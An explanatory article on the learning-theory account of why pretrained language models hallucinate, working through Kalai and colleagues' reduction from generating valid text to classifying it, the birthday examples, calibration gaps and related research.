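# Classification errors in pre-trained language models and how they reach generated text

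## What a pre-trained model learns and what counts as an error

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of what they produce reads well, but some of it is false, including invented article titles and court cases. Such falsehoods are commonly called hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) mention lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research containing fictitious cases.

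One explanation treats hallucination as a problem of classification, the task of sorting items into classes. No program that learns from a finite body of text can tell every true statement from every plausible false one. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from examples, quantifies this limitation, which under certain assumptions gives a minimum rate at which a model generates errors. The explanation took its present form in a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI. Nature published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026.

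The argument is about base models, which are language models that have gone through pretraining, the first stage of training, but not post-training. Post-training includes all later training, such as instruction tuning (practice on sample requests with good answers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The chatbots that people use have gone through both stages.

### Pretraining and generation

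Pretraining starts from a corpus, a very large collection of documents, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). *Large Language Models* (2025), an account for physicists, puts the usual size of a modern corpus at 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens.

Theorists treat each document x as a random draw from a distribution p, which gives every possible text the probability with which it turns up. Nobody can write p down. Pretraining builds a second distribution, p̂, by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until p̂ gives high probability to texts that come from p. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy:

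L(p̂) = − Σₓ p(x) log p̂(x)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to texts drawn from p. With logarithms to base 2, a text that the model gives probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, a text with probability 1/1024 has a loss of ten bits, and a text with probability zero has an infinite loss. The average is lowest when p̂ equals p. Because we can't access p directly, the training program averages over the documents in the corpus instead.

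The formula has no term for truth, and the corpus does not label false statements as false. A false text affects the loss only because probabilities sum to one, so any probability p̂ assigns to it is unavailable for the texts in the corpus.

Current models compute the probability of a text one token at a time, by the chain rule of probability:

p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

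Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To generate text by sampling, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step with the longer text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a variant that takes the most likely token at each step, but the results on error rates concern sampled text.

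The same probabilities can therefore be used for prediction and for generation, but probabilities that suit prediction can produce false statements when a model generates text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". If a model composes such a sentence by sampling, however, the lunch it describes almost certainly never happened.

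### Valid responses and errors

To state a theorem about errors, one has to say what they are. Kalai and colleagues begin with a finite set of plausible texts, which leaves out gibberish, and divide it into two classes. V holds the valid responses and E holds the errors. The generative error rate is the probability that a text sampled from the model falls into E:

err = p̂(E) = Σ p̂(x), summed over all x in E

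If 80 of 1,000 sampled texts are errors, the estimate of err is 8%. The theory also assumes that p(E) = 0, meaning that the training text contains no errors. Real corpora contain many errors, but assuming there are none makes it harder to prove that a model has a minimum error rate. If the minimum holds even for an error-free corpus, it can't be due to errors in the training text.

Texts can be divided into V and E in different ways. For example, E could contain misspellings or wrong sums. To study hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues put every plausible text that contains at least one falsehood in E. They put abstentions, such as "I don't know", in V, since these make no claim.

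This scheme is crude, as the preprint's closing discussion acknowledges. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as a biography with twenty. The scheme doesn't represent degrees of doubt between a flat answer and an abstention. It also doesn't cover answers that are wrong only because of something the prompt leaves out, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines.

An error can contradict the prompt or facts about the world. The preprint illustrates the first kind by asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, and the prompt contains everything needed to find it. In ten independent trials, DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, returned 2 or 3. Two other companies' models did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. For the second kind, the preprint uses Adam Kalai's own birthday. The prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it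 knew it. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Both tests used chatbots that had already gone through post-training, so they illustrate the kinds of error but are weak evidence of how often a base model makes them.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a source document in its prompt, because a program that can detect the contradiction can also filter it out. This check can't catch a wrong birthday if the correct one appears in neither the prompt nor the corpus.

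Researchers call the two kinds intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but they don't all define the terms the same way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then distinguished intrinsic statements, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed from the source but may well be true. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the more recent benchmark HalluLens uses "extrinsic" for responses unsupported by the knowledge the model should have encountered in pretraining.

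These differences can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked for his address. The model answers that he is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what it uses as the reference for truth and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Anyone who applies the theory of V and E has to make the same decision before calculating anything, because the theorems assume that the two sets are already defined.

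### Binary classification

Sorting texts into V and E is a case of binary classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to assign new items to one of two classes, such as photographs of dogs and photographs of cats. Here f(x) is the correct label of item x, and f̂(x) is the label the program assigns. The misclassification rate is the probability that f̂(x) ≠ f(x) when x is drawn from the test distribution. If the two classes are equally common and the program has no information, the rate is 1/2.

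A program that has seen enough English will correctly classify new sentences like "Greetings. How can I help?" as valid and ones like "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as errors, because spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere. But if two grammatical, correctly spelled statements give different dates for a stranger's birthday, no feature of either sentence, and no knowledge of other people's birthdays, helps to identify the true one.

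Statisticians call the failure on the birthdays estimation error. The program had too few examples for what it had to learn, and only data that contain the missing dates can fix this. Approximation error occurs when the type of model does not suit the task. For example, if the valid items lie inside a circle and the errors lie outside it, a program that can separate the classes only with a straight line will misclassify some of them, however many examples it is trained on. Failure to count the letters in DEEPSEEK is closer to this case. Models receive the word as a few tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K in the preprint's illustration), which makes single letters hard to count.

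Learning theory has studied both kinds of misclassification for decades. Kalai and colleagues propose applying those results to generated text. They use the probabilities in p̂ to classify texts as valid or not, then relate the misclassification rate to err.

### Earlier explanations

Many earlier explanations of hallucination blamed the training data, which contain false statements that a model can reproduce and which also go out of date. Kalai and Vempala accept both as causes, but they show that hallucinations remain even if the world never changes and the corpus contains only facts.

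Others attributed errors to word-by-word generation, because a model can start a sentence that it has no reliable way to finish truthfully. After "Adam Kalai was born on", for example, a date has to come next, and if the corpus did not contain the right one, the model's date will probably be wrong.

Kalai and Vempala answer with the chain rule. The logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so training on next tokens and training on whole documents minimise the same quantity. Any distribution over documents, including one that never errs, has an exactly equivalent token-by-token form. They also note that human speakers produce one word at a time. The argument is statistically sound, but Kalai and Vempala say that it does not consider computation. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current models, has limited computation for each token,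 and they acknowledge that it may start sentences it cannot finish truthfully.

Their statistical account first circulated in 2023. It covered arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data, but left out prompts and abstentions. The 2025 preprint added both and derived the earlier result as a special case of the link to classification. Work on the original bounds continues, and *Innovation* (2026) contributes new lower bounds on the hallucination rate.

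### Three models that never err

A proof is necessary because some models make no errors. Kalai and colleagues assume an error-free corpus and give three examples: a model that always abstains, a model that repeats its training text, and a model that matches p exactly.

The abstaining model outputs only "I don't know". Its err is zero, but its cross-entropy loss is infinite because it gives probability zero to every document that makes a claim. Suppose a document in p states an obscure person's birthday, and the date can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus. A model then does best by giving each of 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A date sampled from this model is wrong 364 times out of 365, yet the model's loss on the sentence is far lower than that of the abstaining model, which is never wrong.

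Copying out a random training document is harder to dismiss, because it produces no errors and also does very well on the loss that the training program actually computes. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, shows that when nothing restricts the form of p̂, the exact minimum of that loss is reached by giving each possible next token the frequency with which it followed the preceding string in the corpus. Sampling from those frequencies can produce only strings that occur in the corpus.

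Such a model still fails at the real goal, which is to fit p. It makes no prediction after a string that isn't in the corpus, and it gives new documents probability zero, so its cross-entropy under p is infinite if p can produce any new document. Real models also lack the capacity to store the whole corpus. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement must come from storage. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, their models memorised until they were full and then began to replace specific details with general patterns. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to bigger ones is an extrapolation. If it holds for a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an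 example from the paper, the model's capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store the corpus word for word.

Izzo measured how closely trained models match the corpus frequencies, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The match was almost perfect for about 20% of the test strings, but the two distributions were far apart for many others. The test deliberately mixed short and long strings, both rare and common, so the 20% is not a share of ordinary text. Larger models and more training generally improved the match. All the test strings came from the training corpus, but a model that matches them more closely is still not just copying the corpus, because it also assigns probabilities to strings that the corpus does not contain.

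That leaves p̂ = p. Because p assigns no probability to errors, neither does a model that equals p. But a finite corpus does not determine p. If a woman's birthday never appears in the corpus, the corpus is compatible with 365 versions of p that differ only in the date, and training provides no basis for choosing between them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data.

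A model pretrained on finite data gives some probability to texts outside the corpus, which it must do to write anything new. Some of these texts are valid and others are errors. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model that gives every string a positive probability is bound to hallucinate occasionally, but that nobody would care if this happened once in a billion texts. The question is therefore why models hallucinate as often as they do.

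## Why generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

Kalai and colleagues study how often a base model must err by comparing the task of writing a valid text with the task of telling whether a text is valid. If a base model fits its training text and rarely generates errors, anyone can use its probabilities to sort valid texts from errors with few mistakes. So if nobody can sort the texts reliably, no such model exists. Computer scientists call this type of argument a reduction and often use it to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. Kalai and colleagues believe theirs is the first to connect classification with fitting a probability distribution.

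### The Is-It-Valid problem

Sorting requires a test with known answers, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. A coin toss decides where each example comes from. On heads, the tester draws a text from p, the distribution of the training text, and labels it valid. On tails, the tester draws a text from E, with every error equally likely, and labels it an error. A text x therefore turns up with probability

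D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is in V

D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is in E

where |E| is the number of texts in E. Pretraining supplies only examples of the valid kind, so a base model comes to this test without any labelled errors.

The base model also serves as the classifier f̂. It labels a text x valid if p̂(x), the probability that the model generates x, is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability of drawing any particular error uniformly at random from E.

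The misclassification rate err_iiv is the average of two rates, because the two halves of the test have equal weight. The miss rate is the share of training text that the classifier labels as errors, and the false-alarm rate is the share of E that it labels valid. Their sum is therefore 2 × err_iiv. A classifier that rejects everything has a miss rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, so its err_iiv is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

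### The theorem and its proof

The theorem without prompts holds for every p with p(E) = 0 and every base model p̂:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and δ is the calibration gap. If T is the set of texts whose probability p̂(x) exceeds the threshold, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. For example, if 75% of the model's output is in T but only 70% of the training text is, δ is 0.05. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

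The proof splits the texts at the threshold, into T and the set B of texts whose p̂(x) is at or below it. The error rate splits in the same way:

err = p̂(errors in T) + p̂(errors in B)

The classifier labels everything in T valid, so every error in T is a false alarm. Suppose T contains a errors. Each turns up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so together they add a/(2|E|) to err_iiv. In generation they cost at least twice as much, because the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, which comes to at least a/|E| for all of them. Since a/|E| is also the false-alarm rate,

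p̂(errors in T) ≥ false-alarm rate

In B, the classifier labels everything an error, so its mistakes there are the valid texts. The training distribution gives B a probability of p(B), all of it on valid texts because p(E) = 0, so p(B) is the miss rate. T and B together have probability 1 under both p and p̂. The two distributions therefore differ by as much on B as on T, and p̂(B) is at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts can absorb only a little of this. B contains at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest falls on errors:

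p̂(errors in B) ≥ miss rate − δ − |V|/|E|

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem, because the false-alarm rate and the miss rate sum to 2 × err_iiv.

Rearranging the result gives an upper bound on classification error: err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2. Suppose a model writes statements about birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If δ = 0 and the model errs 2% of the time, its probabilities yield a classifier that is wrong at most about 1.1% of the time. Generation is "at least as hard" as classification in the sense that a model that generates well can also be used to classify well.

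A good classifier doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. Suppose a model has learned every birthday but gives half its probability to a single false sentence. Its err is 0.5, but that sentence almost never appears in the test, so err_iiv is close to zero, and δ can be zero as well. The theorem gives a lower bound on err, and that bound can be far below the true rate. Kalai and colleagues note that the factor of 2 can't be made much larger, because err can't exceed 1 and err_iiv can come close to 1/2 when there is nothing to learn.

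### Half-known birthdays

Suppose the possible texts are statements such as "Person A was born on 3 July", one for each of m people and each of 365 dates. One date per person is right, so V has m texts and E has 364m. The training distribution gives each true statement probability 1/m. Now suppose a model has learned half of the birthdays. It writes about everyone equally often and gives the right date for the people whose birthdays it has learned. For everyone else, it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates.

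The threshold is 1/(364m). A learned birthday has probability 1/m, far above it, and every statement about the other people has probability 1/(365m), just below it. The classifier therefore makes no false alarms, but it rejects the true birthdays of half the people. The miss rate is 0.5, so err_iiv is 0.25. T consists of the learned birthdays, which account for half of the training text and half of the model's output, so δ = 0. The bound is

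2 × 0.25 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.497

The true error rate is slightly higher. Half of the model's statements concern people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and 364 out of 365 of those are false, so err = 0.5 × 364/365 ≈ 0.499. The difference arises because the proof allows a probability of 1/364 for valid texts in B, and this model gives them only 1/730.

Other models that learned the same half of the birthdays also have an err_iiv of 0.25, but they can differ in δ and error rate. The table applies when m is large and the training text contains no abstentions.

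| What the model writes about the other people | δ | Lower bound on err | True err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates, equally often | 0 | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| One date per person, picked at random and never varied | 0.499 | −0.001 | 0.499 |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Nothing; it writes only about people whose birthdays it has learned | 0.5 | −0.003 | 0 |

A negative bound is uninformative, since no error rate can be below zero. The short version of the theorem is that a model that can't distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala remarked that this "can't be true", because a model could always reply "I don't know". As the table shows, such a model's output no longer matches the training distribution, which makes δ large enough to reduce the bound to zero or less.

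The model that fixes on one random date per person also has a large δ, but it errs as often as the model that varies its dates. The theorem misses this case. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava cover cases like it in the older setting of Kalai and Vempala. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They assume that facts are rare among all possible statements, and that the corpus gives no hint about which unseen statements are facts. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that a larger corpus alone can't prevent this as long as the model still innovates.

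### Whether the premises hold

The theorem assumes error-free training text, but real corpora contain errors. Suppose a share η of p falls on errors, and the tester draws its valid examples only from the true part of the corpus. The proof still works, but p(B) may now be as low as (1 − η) times the miss rate, so the bound drops by at most η, or 0.05 if 5% of the corpus is false. The actual error rate probably rises, because a model that matched this p exactly would have an err of 5% instead of zero. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to bring higher error rates for this reason, though they don't prove it.

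*Innovation* makes the premise true by definition, because it defines a fact as any statement that the document distribution can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. This definition removes the difficulty with false training text, but "valid" then no longer means "true".

The test draws errors uniformly, but the proof doesn't assume that a model's own errors are uniform, and there is evidence that they aren't. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) groups incorrect programs from three models by how they behave. On a scale where 1 means that the errors are spread evenly over the groups, GPT-4o scored 0.645, DeepSeek-V3 0.569 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.397. A few wrong solutions made up much of the incorrect output. The theorem still holds, but its floor may be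 far below the model's actual error rate, because the false-alarm rate counts each wrong text once, however often the model generates it.

A tester might prefer a harder test that draws tempting errors more often than silly ones. The proof can be adapted by setting the threshold at q, where no error has a probability above q in the new draw. The term |V|/|E| then becomes |V| × q. Suppose each person in the birthday example has ten tempting wrong dates and the test uses only those. Then q is 1/(10m), and the bound falls from 0.497 to 0.4. The model still errs at a rate of 0.499, so a harder test of this kind only weakens the guarantee.

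The assumption that errors outnumber valid texts matters much more. If every true statement has exactly one false counterpart, as with true/false questions, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is useless unless the classifier does worse than chance. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions that also works with two options. The bound can also be uninformative for requests for advice or a poem, which may have more acceptable answers than unacceptable ones.

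For factual text, the premise usually holds by a wide margin. A short biography with ten details, each with ten plausible values, has 10 billion possible versions, of which only one is entirely correct. Alternative wordings don't change this proportion if true and false statements have equally many. But if the plausible texts included 50 ways of saying "I don't know" for each person in the birthday example, V would grow from m texts to 51m and |V|/|E| from 0.003 to 0.14. This increase overstates how much the bound weakens, because the proof subtracts the probability that the model gives to valid texts in B, and |V|/|E| is only an upper limit on that probability. If the model never uses those 50 phrases, they don't help it avoid errors.

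Kalai and colleagues take the set of plausible texts to be finite "for simplicity". Some such restriction is necessary, because nobody can draw uniformly from an infinite set. It loses little because, as *Innovation* points out, a language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so it can produce only finitely many strings. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) uses the same fact against an earlier impossibility proof that relied on infinitely many samples. It argues that with enough data, the training set would contain every possible sample, and all errors would be avoidable in theory. This is correct but of little practical use, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 20 tokens, while the largest corpora have around 10¹⁴ tokens. Most of these strings are gibberish, but Kalai and colleagues show that the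 theorem still holds if nonsense forms a third class that counts towards err and never appears in the test.

The sharp line between V and E is harder to defend as a description of language. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) restates the Is-It-Valid problem and argues for graded notions of hallucination, in which a text gets real-valued scores on several scales. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues justify the line by analogy with learning theory, whose results about classifying pictures of dogs and cats hold without anyone deciding how to label pictures that contain both. The theorem holds for any division into V and E, so classifying a disputed text differently changes the quantities in the inequality, but the inequality still holds.

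This flexibility also makes it possible to account for degrees of error. Suppose someone rates the severity of each text's errors from 0 to 1, with all training text at 0. For any cutoff, the texts above it can serve as E and the rest as V, and each such division gives its own lower bound on the error rate. The average severity of the model's output equals the average of its error rates over all cutoffs, so averaging the bounds gives a lower bound on average severity. The bound is probably weakest for the most severe errors, because a higher cutoff shrinks E and enlarges V. This method doesn't work when validity depends on something the prompt leaves out, because the same answer can then be valid in one case and an error in another.

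### A separate and better classifier

The preprint calls generation "in some sense harder" than answering yes/no questions about validity, and the Nature version restricts the claim to calibrated models. The claim is still open to objection, because err_iiv is the error rate of one particular classifier, which applies a threshold of 1/|E| to the base model's probabilities. Another program might classify the same texts much better. For example, a calculator can reject "3 + 8 = 12" whatever probability a model gives it.

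A better classifier does help where one exists. Suppose a perfect filter discarded every false statement generated by the model with half-known birthdays. The err of the remaining output would be zero. This is consistent with the theorem because filtering creates a new distribution with its own err_iiv and δ. After filtering, each true birthday that the model hadn't learned has probability 1/(183m), which is above the threshold of 1/(364m), so the classifier now accepts it and err_iiv is zero as well. The lower bound for the original model still holds, but it doesn't apply to the combination of model and filter.

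However, the filter needs information about which text is valid, and an argument in the preprint's proof for arbitrary facts shows that it can't get this information for facts missing from the training data. Take a person whose birthday isn't in the data. The classifier can't depend on the date, so we can treat the birthday as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for this person. It then rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365, which is the miss rate. The share of the 364 wrong dates that it accepts is k/365 in expectation, which is the false-alarm rate. The two rates add up to 1 for every k, so their average, the expected misclassification rate, is exactly 1/2.

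For a person whose birthday is missing from the training data, a classifier has an expected error rate of 1/2 whether it rejects all dates, accepts all of them or accepts only one. Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to the model's own thresholded probabilities, but it requires only that the classifier was trained without access to the missing date. It therefore also applies to any separate classifier trained on the same data. In the birthday example, half of the people are unknown, so the expected err_iiv of any such classifier is at least 0.25. A classifier can do better by chance, but this effect averages out over many people.

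A separate classifier could have one advantage over the base model because its training set may include labelled errors. But these errors reveal very little about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If the data rule out one date as a person's birthday, the best achievable misclassification rate for that person falls from 0.500 to 0.499. To do much better, the classifier would need the correct birthday or a list of nearly all the wrong dates.

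A program can get around the missing facts by rejecting every statement that the training data don't support. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this "closed world", in which every unseen statement counts as false. Everything is learnable here, because the program only has to distinguish the facts it has seen from everything else. They show that a program with limited memory still makes mistakes. In the limit where facts are a vanishing fraction of plausible statements, a program that accepts every stored fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

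For ε = 1/1000, that is about ten bits. With 364 wrong dates per person, such a program would still accept more than one false date for every three people. Each halving of ε requires another bit per fact, unless the program drops some of the facts. The limit applies to any classifier that thresholds a score, whether the score comes from the model's probabilities or from a direct estimate of truth. Checking the output afterwards with the same memory can trade false alarms for misses, but it can't reduce both below the limit.

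Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so ten bits would take about three parameters. However, Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts is much smaller than the total, because grammar and reasoning compete for the same parameters and do more to reduce the training loss. They also derive the best use of limited memory under a logarithmic loss, in which the program gives high scores to all facts and gives each false statement either a score of zero or the same score as a fact. No threshold can separate the falsehoods it accepts from facts. Guo and Li found this tendency in small transformers that they trained on random strings, and in pretrained models that they fine-tuned on synthetic identifiers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The theorem describes an idealised case, but it shows that missing data aren't the only obstacle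 to a good classifier.

### Other objections to the reduction

A 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, summarised in *Innovation*, seems to directly contradict the claim that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it, because generation is easier than recognition in their setting. Their program receives only valid strings from an unknown language. Theorists have known since 1967 that identifying the language from such data is impossible in general, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can still learn to generate new strings that all belong to it.

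The two results are compatible because they set different requirements for the generator. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program may keep to a small, safe part of the language. A base model has to reproduce the whole training distribution, and one that kept to a safe part would have a large δ, like the model that writes only about people whose birthdays it has learned. Kalai and colleagues cite further work on this trade-off between validity and breadth, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid strings or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

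*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also drew a sceptical reading on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The post, *Paper close reading*, covers only the introduction and says that the rest of the paper might well answer its doubts. One doubt was that the reduction would be "the trivial one", which puts a threshold on a generative model's probabilities and relates the resulting classifier to the error rate. The paper does use that reduction, and the proof is short and only involves adding up probabilities. The inequality also can't explain by itself why err_iiv would be large for any given kind of text. That takes a separate argument, such as the one about birthdays chosen after training, and the value of the reduction depends on how many such arguments learning theory can provide.

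The post also suggests that the paper may conflate the classifier implicit in the base model with the reward model that grades answers in post-training, and with problems that no classifier could solve. The theorem on base models does not conflate these. Its only classifier is the thresholded p̂, and it involves no reward model. The post also raises limited model capacity, which enters the theorem through err_iiv. The theorem holds for every p̂, including a model that is too small for its task, and the preprint includes a version that replaces err_iiv with the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach.

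The same post questions whether purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations. Its example is a chatbot that solves x² + 2x − 1 = 0 correctly until the last line, where it writes 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. The theorem can apply to this error, because E may contain wrong calculations as well as wrong birthdays. But the argument that no classifier can beat chance doesn't apply, since anyone can check the answer by substituting it into the equation. The share of a model's false output that involves arbitrary facts has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the reduction.

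## Calibration and why pretraining produces it

The lower bound on err subtracts the calibration gap δ, so it guarantees errors only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could easily lower its loss. The argument works well for short statements such as birthdays, but for long documents it needs an assumption that measurements on real models put in doubt.

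In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid called a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she predicts. A much weaker requirement is that, across all the days when her forecast exceeds some threshold, her average forecast matches the share of those days on which it rains.

The gap δ is a check of this weaker kind. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T, the set of texts with p̂(x) above 1/|E|, and the share of training text that does. To estimate it, Kalai and colleagues suggest sampling training texts and generated texts, then counting how many in each sample exceed the threshold. This doesn't require judging which texts are true, but it does require knowing |E|, which is easy to count for birthdays and very hard to count for documents in general.

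A model can be calibrated and still useless, like a forecaster who announces the annual average every morning. The equivalent for text is the uniform distribution, which gives every plausible text the probability 1/(|V| + |E|). This is below 1/|E|, so T is empty and δ = 0. If the plausible texts are statements about birthdays, such a model is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala add the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated for the next word but write mostly gibberish, so Kalai and Vempala define calibration over the pieces of information in a text instead of its tokens.

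### Other measures of calibration

Most experiments report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts a model's predictions by confidence into bins, often ten, and measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a model is 75% confident on average in one bin and right 60% of the time, that bin contributes 0.15 times its share of the predictions.

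δ can be zero when ECE is large, because ECE covers all levels of confidence and δ covers only one threshold. Overestimates and underestimates above that threshold may cancel out in δ. ECE also compares confidence with correctness, while δ compares generated text with training text.

Studies also measure confidence in different ways. On multiple-choice tests, it is usually the probability that the model assigns to an answer letter as the next token. Other experiments ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration of this stated confidence doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, although it hallucinates every time. If the model instead always answered correctly but still reported 0%, it would never hallucinate and would have the largest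 possible calibration error.

### The rescaling argument

Take a trained model and multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s. Leave the other texts alone, then divide everything by a constant Z(s) so that the probabilities sum to one again:

p̂ₛ(x) = s × p̂(x) / Z(s) if x is in T

p̂ₛ(x) = p̂(x) / Z(s) otherwise

Z(s) = s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)

The set T stays as it was for the original model. The factor s changes the loss only for texts in T, which make up a share p(T) of the training distribution, while Z(s) changes it for every text. With natural logarithms, the new loss is

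L(p̂ₛ) = L(p̂) − p(T) log s + log Z(s)

and its slope is

dL/ds = −p(T)/s + p̂(T)/Z(s)

At s = 1 the model is unchanged and Z(1) = 1, so the slope is p̂(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model isn't at a local minimum.

Suppose 75% of a model's output is in T but only 70% of the training text is. The best choice of s is about 0.78, which brings the model's share down to 70%. This lowers the loss by only about 0.009 bits per text, whereas a stranger's birthday alone adds 8.5 bits. The reduction grows roughly with the square of δ, so the loss favors removing large gaps much more strongly than small ones.

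The argument assumes that some setting of the model's parameters comes close to the rescaled distribution, and that training has reached a point where no small change of this kind would lower the loss. It also concerns the loss on p, whereas training minimises the loss on the corpus. A model that has memorised its corpus can have a very low training loss and still have a large δ.

Whether a model can carry out the rescaling depends on the text. A language model works one token at a time, so it has to turn the factor s into changes to its next-token probabilities. Let g be the probability that a text with a given beginning will end up in T. The chain rule then requires the model to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

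[1 + (s − 1) × g(beginning plus token)] / [1 + (s − 1) × g(beginning)]

This is easy for a statement about a birthday. Once the model has written the name, g is close to one if the model has learned the date and close to zero if it hasn't. For a long article, g depends on everything the model has yet to write.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop this idea for answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They prove that a model is calibrated over such groups exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in its top answer would lower the loss. To apply this result to real models, they assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, a step for which they have only partial proofs. They then predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can estimate, before writing the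 first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

### What avoiding the errors costs

In the half-known birthdays example, the model that writes only about people whose birthdays it has learned makes no errors. All of its output is in T, but only half of the training text is, so its δ is 0.5 and the bound is uninformative.

Its loss is infinite, though, and rescaling can't help because any multiple of zero is still zero. Suppose a slightly less extreme model devotes 1% of its output to the other people, spread evenly over the 365 dates. It errs about 1% of the time and has a δ of 0.49. Setting s to 1/99 reduces the learned birthdays to half of the output and brings δ to zero. This lowers the loss by 2.3 bits per statement but raises the error rate from 1% to 49.9%.

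Rearranging the theorem gives the general rule:

δ ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − err

A model that has learned half the birthdays and never errs must have a δ of at least 0.497. However fluently a model writes, if its probabilities can't separate true dates from false ones, it can avoid errors only by departing from the training distribution, for example by abstaining more often or writing only about people whose birthdays it has learned. Researchers have tried this in simulations by deliberately miscalibrating models. But a miscalibrated model can still make many errors, as does one that picks a random date for each person and always gives that date. A rise in calibration error after post-training is therefore not evidence that a model hallucinates less.

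### Base and post-trained models on short answers

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. Yet the two did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so the model probably didn't become less calibrated because it lost knowledge.

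In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six pairs of open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and calculated ECE over the probabilities of all four options. They also asked the models to state a percentage for each option. In the table, "tuned" means the instruction-tuned version in its usual chat format.

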